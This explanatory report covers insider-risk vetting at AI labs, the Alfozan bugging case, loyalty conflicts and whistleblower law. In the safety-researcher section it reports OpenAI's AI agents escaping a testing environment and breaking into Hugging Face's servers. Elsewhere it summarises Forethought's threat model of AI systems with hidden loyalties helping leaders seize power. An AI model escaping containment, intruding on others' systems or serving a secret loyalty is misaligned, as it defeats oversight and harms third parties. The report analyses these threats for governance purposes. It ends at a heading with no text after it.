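### Continuous vetting in the US government

The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. The weakness of this system became obvious in September 2013, when Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him twice since the Navy cleared him in 2008, but he kept his clearance both times.

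The government has since moved to continuous vetting, in which computers search records on cleared people all the time. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people. The searches cover seven kinds of data: eligibility for access, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and public records.

A match produces an alert, which a human reviews. The reviewer checks whether the alert concerns the right person and contains something serious that the agency didn't already know. If so, an investigator gathers the facts, and an adjudicator decides the case under the same SEAD-4 guidelines that apply to new applicants. The agency can help the person deal with the problem, for example by agreeing on a plan to repay a debt, or it can suspend or revoke the clearance.

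Officials say continuous vetting finds problems years earlier than the old reviews did. This is almost certainly true, because under a ten-year cycle, a debt that arose at a random time would go unchecked for five years on average. But finding debts and arrests sooner does not necessarily mean finding more insiders, and the government has published much less about that.

In 2017 GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which was responsible for the programme, had no plan for monitoring and measuring the programme's performance. A useful measure would show how many alerts led to action, how many wasted an innocent person's time, and whether the system had ever raised an alert about each insider who was discovered some other way. Counting the people enrolled or the alerts raised would not provide this information.

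Jack Teixeira's case suggests that colleagues can't always be relied on to report what they see. Teixeira was a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023, well after the Defense Department had finished enrolling its workforce in continuous vetting. Records of debts and arrests would not have revealed what he was doing. People in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, and the Air Force's inspector general found that some of them deliberately failed to report all they knew.

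An AI company lacks the records to reproduce the government's system. With an employee's consent, it can pay a commercial service to monitor their court and credit records. It also has detailed logs of what people do on its computers. Those logs are more useful than a credit report for catching someone like Teixeira, provided somebody reads them.

### Training, reports and monitoring at AI companies

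AI companies have begun to treat their staff as targets for foreign intelligence. According to Mint, OpenAI warns staff in training sessions that competitors and states may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. It also tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

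The companies are also hiring people who used to do this work for governments. Counterintelligence jobs are new at frontier AI companies and mostly pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to research by Revelio Labs cited in *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. In a job advertisement, Anthropic calls itself "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for state-backed attackers.

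Training costs little, and it addresses the changes that no database records. It is hard to tell whether it works, because none of these companies publishes how many approaches its staff report, but a lab could check its own numbers. If recruiters approach one in 100 of the invented lab's 600 most sensitive staff each year, the security team should receive about six reports a year. If it receives none, it is more likely that the staff are keeping quiet than that nobody is interested in the lab.

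Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insiders, argues that companies that verify a person's identity and then trust what they do will miss threats that develop later. This is a better point than Randy Watt's claim to reporters that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Watt's firm carries out security assessments, and people who sell security tend to describe the threat in alarming terms. He offered no data for this ratio, and nobody has any.

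Security teams have the least influence over the people at the top. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates that 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive, because it reminds people of James Bond. His figure is a guess, but the risk has since become harder to dismiss. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 as the company dealt with reports of two affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. Kathy Lavinder, a recruiter of security staff, says that security teams "don't have a veto" over how executives live. A board can still require executives to report close new relationships under the same rules as everyone else.

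### The Alfozan case up to August 2026

The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, raise the question of what an employer could have seen at each stage. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, and no jury has heard the evidence, so most of what follows is the prosecution's account.

California law gives employers much more freedom once they have a specific suspicion. A lab can monitor its own computers, doors and meeting rooms if it tells staff. It generally can't ask employees to hand over personal messages or passwords unless it reasonably believes they are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. So the first sign of trouble usually has to come from the lab's own systems, a colleague or public information.

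Alfozan studied at MIT, spent five years as an engineer at Meta and became a US permanent resident in September 2020. OpenAI hired him for its product team in July 2025. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he had no criminal record, citing the prosecutors' memorandum. An ordinary background check would have shown a well-qualified man with good references.

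His pay would have reassured an assessor. He earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million grant of shares when he joined. Assessors check for debt to find people who need money, and there is no sign that he needed it.

His ties to Saudi Arabia were public. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reported that he was listed as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh. In an Arabic podcast, he said he wanted to build expertise in the United States before eventually going home, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had advised him to do this in 2016. He also spoke of forming a group of Saudi professionals in the Bay Area to advise companies in the kingdom.

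An employer could lawfully have learned all this by asking every recruit about outside positions and searching for public information. These facts would not have been grounds for rejecting him. Many immigrants hope to go home one day, and he was not hiding it, since he discussed it on a podcast. But a position at a foreign investment firm is a conflict of interest for an AI engineer. A lab could have asked him to give it up, or kept him away from information about the lab's dealings with Saudi companies.

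Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit Alfozan over WhatsApp in 2025 and 2026, writing that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. Alfozan agreed, but said he wouldn't leave until his shares vested (became his to keep). OpenAI could not lawfully have read these messages routinely. It could have learned of them only if he had reported them, as the SL5 Standard would require from SenL-3 upwards.

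OpenAI did know when his shares were due to vest. A lab could schedule a conversation with people in sensitive posts shortly before a large share grant vests, without reading anybody's messages.

The SL5 Standard's review intervals would have been poorly timed in this case. Counting from July 2025, a 13-month review would have fallen in August 2026, just before the first alleged recordings. It might have found the venture-capital post but would have been too early to find a recorder. An 18-month review would have fallen in January 2027, three months after the arrest.

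### The recorder and the arrest

The alleged signs began to appear in OpenAI's own systems in September 2026. Officials from the Saudi communications ministry visited the company on 9 September. Alfozan looked up the visit in an internal tool and then asked for background, including Slack messages, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report. That month the minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. Alfozan also opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

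He allegedly made many other queries before 28 September. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* lists their subjects as building addresses, meeting room capacities and calendars, the whereabouts of senior leaders, and meetings with outside partners. OpenAI could have seen these queries at any time because it ran the tool.

The queries might still not have raised suspicion. New employees look for meeting rooms every day, and someone from Saudi Arabia might be curious about a visit by Saudi officials. The queries look suspicious together because an engineer on the product team had no obvious need to know where executives met their partners. A system that compared queries with people's jobs might have flagged the combination, but it might also have flagged many executive assistants and office managers until the lab adjusted it to ignore them.

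The recordings left few traces that an employer could see. A prosecutor told the court that investigators later found 540 audio files on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings. The Financial Times puts the total at more than 160 hours. Prosecutors say the files date from throughout September, and that he sorted them by date, renamed them by subject and uploaded at least some to Dropbox, a file-storage service. He allegedly did all this on personal equipment. Software that detects the copying of company files would have missed the recordings, because recording a meeting doesn't involve copying a company file.

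Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account in the name of Alfozan's wife to ask how to build, conceal and remotely control a recorder. Some of the prompts contained the unique hardware address of the device that OpenAI later found. The Los Angeles Times reports that the complaint does not name the chatbot. An employer has no right to see a spouse's account with another company. A lab that ran the chatbot would hold the conversations, but searching customers' chats to monitor staff would be alarming.

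Prosecutors believe Alfozan plugged the recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 28 September. It was a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $24, wrapped in toilet paper. He had no authority to use the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. Cameras elsewhere in the building recorded him nearby, but the room had none.

OpenAI's security team found the device during a sweep two days later, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device had booked one-way ticket*. The sweep worked and intruded on nobody's privacy, but it may have come late. If prosecutors are right about the dates, most of September's recordings came from another recorder or from earlier visits, so someone recorded meetings for weeks before anyone noticed.

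Once OpenAI had a specific suspicion, it moved quickly, using its AI models to analyse the device and identify the person responsible, and installing a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera recorded Alfozan apparently looking behind the television. At about the same time, security staff found a similar recorder and his wallet in a bag he had left in another room. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

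Alfozan was arrested three days before he, his wife and their baby were due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh. OpenAI presumably knew that he was about to start two months of parental leave, but could infer very little from that. A lab that treated new fathers as security risks would raise many false alarms and soon face lawsuits.

### The defence and the court case

Alfozan's lawyers give innocent explanations for much of this. La Nación's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, an Associated Press report, says he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation because the family planned to spend his leave in Saudi Arabia. He had an interview for US citizenship in November and always meant to come back. In a filing on 20 November, his lawyer wrote that he had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his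 phone. The defence describes him as a tinkerer with no motive worse than too much curiosity.

Prosecutors emphasised that a Saudi military official booked the flight on which the defendant's wife and son left the day after the arrest. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, the defence says that the official is her brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem and that she plans to return. If so, the official was a relative helping out, and an assessor who sees only the records can easily mistake such help for an alarming foreign contact.

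Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, objected to the attention paid to his client's nationality. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," he wrote to The National (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). That is a sound rule for employers. The evidence against Alfozan, such as it is, consists of recordings, queries and video, and it would look just as bad whatever his nationality.

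Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October, even though the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October on the single recording charge, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Prosecutors had warned in October that more serious charges might follow. By late November they had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

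They nonetheless say that his computer held trade-secret material. In a filing on 23 November, they added that his phone contained a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. The two positions are compatible because having secret material doesn't prove theft, which also depends on what the person intended to do with it.

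On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. The next day prosecutors filed a motion to revoke the release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him an incentive to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they were due to argue the motion before a federal judge on 3 December. Jury selection is scheduled for 20 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

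### What monitoring costs

A lab that wanted to catch the next hidden recorder could monitor everything its staff do at work. The first problem would be false alarms, which are worse for continuous monitoring than for a single screening because the software can wrongly flag people every week. Suppose it flags 1 per cent of the invented lab's 600 most sensitive staff each week, or 312 flags a year. If each person has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of turning against the lab, it should expect 0.6 real cases a year. That is about 520 flags for each real case, even if the software missed nobody.

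One investigator could handle all the flags at four hours each. The effect on the staff is more worrying than the workload, since about 41 per cent of them would come under suspicion at least once a year if the flags fell at random. The lab could require two unrelated warning signs in the same week before anyone looks at a person's file. This would cut the false alarms to about three a year, but it would miss an insider who gave only one sign at a time.

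Monitoring also collects a lot of private information about people who have done nothing wrong. Work accounts contain messages about illnesses, job interviews and marital trouble, so logs of them carry the same risk of theft as the screening files. The logs can also identify employees who criticise the company. Staff know this, and some will start discussing sensitive work on personal phones, where the lab can't protect it.

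Resentment is the drawback of monitoring that is hardest to measure. In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Chase Thiel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who believed their employer was monitoring them electronically were more likely to cheat on a task than people who didn't. The researchers think this is because monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct. They also found that the effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly. Cheating on a task is very different from stealing model weights, so the study is only weak evidence of what might happen in an AI lab.

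Even a small effect could matter, though. With monthly automated checks, the lab in the earlier example took an average of 4.7 months to discover that someone had turned, instead of 6.5. If resentment of those checks raised each person's yearly chance of turning from 0.1 per cent to about 0.14 per cent, the lab would have paid for the software and still have as many undiscovered insiders at work on an average day as before.

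This is a good reason to monitor the material and the rooms more closely than the people. Regular sweeps, alerts on unusual access to sensitive files and a camera at the door of a secure room upset hardly anyone, and a sweep found the recorder at OpenAI. Checks on people's finances and outside contacts are more intrusive, and a lab should reserve them for the 100 or so posts in its highest grades and the researchers who know most of the training recipe.

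A lab should also tell staff what it records, and have someone outside the employee's chain of command approve any search of an individual's messages. When an inquiry finds nothing, the lab should tell the person and delete the file unless the law requires keeping it. An employee who has been through a fair inquiry is more likely to report a stranger who approaches them at a playground than one who found out by accident that the company had been reading their messages.

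## Loyalty to the project, to its leaders and to the public

A lab that vets its own staff asks about foreign contacts, second jobs and past security breaches. The people who pass tend to follow company rules and have few ties elsewhere, but the lab learns little about whom or what they are loyal to. In most companies, the chief executive ultimately decides what the project permits. If loyalty means using access only as the project permits, a lab can therefore unintentionally select for obedience to one person.

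### Where loyalties conflict

Staff can be loyal to their employer, a leader, their country, the law or the public. These loyalties usually lead to the same behaviour, such as keeping a laptop secure, so an assessor rarely sees which one a person puts first.

Daniel Kokotajlo had to choose between his employer and the public when he left OpenAI in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused because he wanted to be free to warn people about the technology. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

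Loyalty to a leader conflicted with the authority of the institution in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Altman soon returned. Staff may have signed out of devotion to him, but they also had shares to protect and may have thought the board had blundered.

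The dispute over military use of Anthropic's models set the company against its own government. An engineer who put the armed forces' wishes first might have wanted to remove the company's limits on that use, and a colleague loyal first to the company would have defended them, though both could sincerely have called themselves patriots.

The law can conflict with a manager's instructions. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An engineer whose manager wants to hide such an incident must disobey either the manager or the law.

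Loyalty to the public is the hardest kind to assess, because people disagree about what the public needs. A researcher who posts model weights online for everyone to use and a colleague who reports the theft may both believe they are serving the public. A lab can't accept that belief as an excuse for breaking security rules.

American soldiers and civil servants swear to support the Constitution, not the president. A lab could copy this by asking staff to commit to written rules that also bind its executives and give everyone a lawful way to object.

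### If the leaders are the danger

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader who controlled those systems would no longer need their cooperation.

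Forethought worries that AI systems could be loyal to a leader, either openly or in secret. A chief executive could have systems secretly trained to serve them, and those systems could build the same loyalty into their successors, including ones an army later buys. A few executives or officials could also keep for themselves systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They could justify this on security grounds, and Forethought expects that employees would find it hard to stop them.

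All of this requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, and the first two routes also require governments or armed forces to deploy it. But a lab's choice of staff matters before then. Forethought points out that giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty currently takes a lot of technical work, so it would be very hard to do unnoticed. The people most likely to notice are those the lab vets most thoroughly.

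Suppose a chief executive needs the help of 25 engineers for such a scheme, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 93 per cent. If the lab has chosen its engineers for personal loyalty and each has only a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, that falls to 22 per cent. If each has the original 10 per cent chance but the scheme needs only five engineers, it is 41 per cent. Keeping access to a small group protects well against theft, but it also makes it less likely that someone will report such a scheme, even if nobody selects for obedience. Once AI can do the engineers' work, the chief executive may not need any of them.

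The main reply is that leaks and theft endanger the public too. A lab that let 450 people copy its weights to restrain its chief executive would give a foreign state 450 people to approach, and a stolen model without safeguards could help someone make a biological weapon. Forethought accepts much of this. It recommends strong information security and lists foreign adversaries among those who might insert a hidden loyalty, but it wants the security to work against senior executives as well.

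A lab can satisfy both concerns to a large extent, because people can check how a model is trained and used without being able to copy it. Forethought recommends that developers:

- audit models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties;
- train models to refuse to help with a coup;
- share information about what their systems can do and how they use their compute;
- give several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities.

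It also recommends that governments oversee developers more closely and buy military AI from more than one supplier. Closer oversight still carries some security risk, since an auditor who reads the training code learns valuable methods.

The same reasoning applies to the vetting process. Someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive should decide the cases, and executives should go through the process themselves. Assessors could also give credit to candidates who have refused an improper instruction and reported it through the right channel.

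Forethought admits that a leader trying to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. It trusts government oversight and technically enforced terms of service more, because no single leader can remove them.

### The Oppenheimer case

Screening can also remove dissenters even when nobody is planning a coup. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and after a hearing in spring 1954 a review board voted two to one against restoring it.

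The board's majority found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but held his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. On 29 June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one to withhold his clearance, one day before it was due to expire. They said they based the decision on his character and associations, not his opinions about the bomb.

Oppenheimer's record gave an honest assessor reason to worry. He had Communist friends and relatives, and he admitted lying to security officers about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union in the 1940s. But the commission had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947. By 1954 he had made powerful enemies in the argument over nuclear weapons, including the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss.

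Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, because the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it looked into an employee's old breach only after the employee opposed the release of a model. Before withdrawing someone's access, an adjudicator should ask when the lab first learned of the breach and how it treated others who had done the same thing.

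### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the dispute grew out of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in the outside evaluator METR to investigate. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

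*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. METR's inquiry was limited, but its report in late August alarmed many people in the field.

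Meanwhile, Balesni drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that would hide from people a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. He says he removed company secrets from the proposal and had OpenAI's authorisation to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then Redwood's chief scientist, and METR had also hired him to help with the Hugging Face logs.

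On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Security officers examined the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

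OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

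All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying the company told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

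Wang says the company's reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked nearly a year earlier. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence fits more than one explanation. The researchers could have broken a rule without believing they had shared a secret, or OpenAI could have used a minor breach as a pretext. To tell which is right, outsiders would need to see the policies, the messages and how the company treated other staff who did the same things. Some of the messages may no longer exist, which would make it harder for either side to prove its case.

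Zvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This is a good request whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

The letter also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from outside auditing. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that all three researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

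### Legal protection for reporting dangers

Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further.

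| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53's rules for developers | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could allow theft |
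| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can investigate |
| What a wronged employee can get | Court orders against the employer and legal fees, as well as remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

Neither would protect someone for going to a journalist or posting a warning online. SB 53 also sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Institute for Law & AI worries that staff will keep quiet because they can't calculate whether a new danger is large enough. It also notes that the law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, and that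 the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. All employees do have protection if they report a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53.

The provision on the burden of proof may help employees most. An employee first has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. If the three OpenAI researchers relied on this section, their conversations with METR probably wouldn't be protected, because an outside evaluator is not among the listed recipients. Warnings to their managers might be protected if the researchers had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic.

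The federal bill would help vetting directly by protecting reports of weak security. For example, an employee could tell a regulator that a lab had given someone the weights before finishing the background check. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to broaden it before passing it.

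Congress could also weaken California's law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a House proposal to override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. One sponsor's office said the proposal would replace California's frontier safety law, SB 53, with federal rules. The law's whistleblower section might survive because it belongs to the state's labour code, but that is uncertain.

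### Keeping protected reports out of vetting decisions

The law can punish retaliation afterwards, but a lab's vetting policy can make it less likely. A lab could adopt a rule that protected reports, internal criticism and lawful political activity never count against anyone by themselves, as SEAD-4 does for mental-health counselling.

Without such a rule, assessors could easily mistake a common opinion for a warning sign. Before her dismissal, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others, a group she guessed was about 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier-lab employees, had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. At that rate, treating a signature as a sign of disloyalty would flag 160 to 200 people in the invented lab of 2,000, nearly all of them presumably loyal.

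The office that receives reports should keep them separate from the vetting files. SB 53 already requires large developers to give the staff it covers an anonymous internal channel for reports and to send monthly updates to anyone who makes one. Vetting staff should have no access to this channel and should never try to identify who used it.

An employee who steals files could make a report to gain protection, so a report can't give anyone permanent immunity. SB 53 allows employers to discipline people for conduct unrelated to their report. If a lab has evidence that someone who made a report is copying weights, it should suspend their access immediately but keep paying them while a reviewer outside their chain of command examines the case. The lab should have to state in writing which rule the person broke, when and how, and show how it treated others who broke the same rule. It could apply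 this procedure to anyone who has made a protected report in the past year, if they agree to let the reviewer know about the report.

A lab should give staff who work with outside evaluators more specific rules about which subjects they may discuss, which messaging apps they may use and how long to keep the messages. A complete record would protect an honest employee as well as the lab.

### Loyalty in both directions

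Employees' loyalty may also depend on how their employer treats them. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, calls its version of this idea "bi-directional loyalty". Its *Developing an Operational Measure of Bi-Directional Loyalty for Insider Risk* (2024) defines this as a positive mutual reliance between an organisation and an employee whose goals and values overlap. It has three parts: the employee's loyalty to the organisation, the employee's belief that the organisation is loyal in return, and any sense of obligation or of being stuck there.

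MITRE's researchers reviewed about 50 papers on commitment to employers and found no agreed definition and mostly weak measures. They wrote a 78-item questionnaire, cut it to 28 items and tested it on 209 employees of a defence company in Washington. The answers were internally consistent, which suggests the items measure related things. This consistency doesn't show that people with low scores are more likely to steal or leak.

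The researchers also asked 65 managers to rate their staff's loyalty and compared the ratings with the employees' own answers. The managers could not reliably identify an individual's level of loyalty, but their average ratings reflected their teams' averages. A lab could therefore use the questionnaire to find a team with low morale, but not to decide who should have access to the weights. MITRE nevertheless suggests that the measure could contribute to individual risk scores, which seems premature given how inaccurately managers rated individuals.

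MITRE's *Developing an Operational Measure of Bi-Directional Loyalty for Insider Threat* describes only a plan to test whether bi-directional loyalty predicts insider risk, which nobody had done when MITRE published it. MITRE already calls improving this loyalty a relatively safe, simple and inexpensive way to reduce the risk. The idea is plausible, and the experiment by Thiel and colleagues, in which fair treatment weakened the link between monitoring and cheating, gives it a little indirect support. A lab has good reasons to keep its promises to staff and explain its decisions even if the theory is wrong, but it shouldn't relax its controls on the weights because a survey shows that people are happy.

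## Checking a project's claims about its people from outside

Suppose an AI project announces that its analysts are loyal and lack the means to build a system of their own. A regulator, rival company or foreign government might want to rely on that statement, but none of them has met the analysts or read their files.

A project that announces it has vetted its people makes three claims: it has a vetting procedure, it followed the procedure, and the people who passed deserve trust. An outsider can confirm in an afternoon that the procedure exists, but confirming that the project followed it takes weeks and a lot of cooperation. Nobody, including the project, can show directly that the people deserve trust.

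### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure exists | Written policies, the list of graded posts, the vetting team's budget | A project can write a good policy and ignore it |
| The project followed it | Sampled files, access logs, dated decisions, test exercises | The files may leave people out or record careless interviews |
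| The people deserve trust | Incident records, conduct over several years | A project that detects nothing also has a clean record |

In the invented lab of 2,000 people, 100 hold posts in the two highest grades. Suppose the lab skipped the referee interviews for ten of them. An auditor who picks 20 of the 100 files at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the lab made only one exception, for a founder's old friend, the chance falls to 20 per cent, so an auditor who relies on sampling will probably miss a single favour. Reading all 100 files would take one person five weeks at two hours a file, so the auditor may as well do that and sample only the lower grades.

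The auditor should look at the computer systems before the vetting files, because someone the lab forgot to vet has no file and can't appear in a sample of them. If 28 accounts can copy the weights and the vetting team lists 25 custodians, the auditor has three accounts to ask about.

Test exercises show how well the procedure works on a difficult case. With the agreement of a few senior people, the auditor could submit a job candidate with an invented referee, or have a trusted employee register a company without declaring it. Most labs would run only a few such tests, so they would get only a rough estimate of how often the procedure works. A lab that catches ten planted cases out of ten could still have a true catch rate as low as 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A candidate whom a foreign intelligence service has spent a year preparing would also be harder to catch than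 one an auditor made up.

Trustworthiness is harder to check because it is partly a negative claim. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain the general problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence. Likewise, an auditor can confirm the outside posts an analyst declared, but not that there are no others. Loyalty is even harder to check, since a disloyal intention may leave no trace until the person acts.

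An auditor could try to test loyalty by having an actor offer staff money for the weights. A refusal would show only that the person turned down one offer from a stranger, and staff who learned of the trick would trust their employer less. An honest auditor can report only how and when the project looked for signs of disloyalty and of the means to build a system, and what it found.

### Why the evidence ages

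If 15 per cent of the people in the 100 most sensitive posts leave each year and the lab replaces them, about 39 of the posts will have new holders three years after an audit. More people also gain access over time, and findings about who has the means to build a system go out of date as training gets cheaper.

A year without reported incidents may mean that nobody attempted a theft or that nobody noticed one. Suppose a regulator thinks a lab's vetting is equally likely to be good or bad. With good vetting, each of the lab's 100 staff has a 0.05 per cent chance of attempting a theft each year, and with bad vetting 0.2 per cent. The lab notices half of all attempts. It would report a clean year about 98 per cent of the time with good vetting and 90 per cent of the time with bad vetting. A clean year would raise the regulator's confidence in the vetting from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent.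 Ten clean years in a row would raise it to 68 per cent, but by then about 80 per cent of the original staff would have left.

A lab that failed to notice any attempts would report a clean record every year. A few small incidents that the lab found quickly and recorded honestly are probably better evidence of good security than an empty log. Outsiders also have no established measure to use, since even the US government expanded continuous vetting without a plan for measuring how well it worked.

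### A check that someone can repeat

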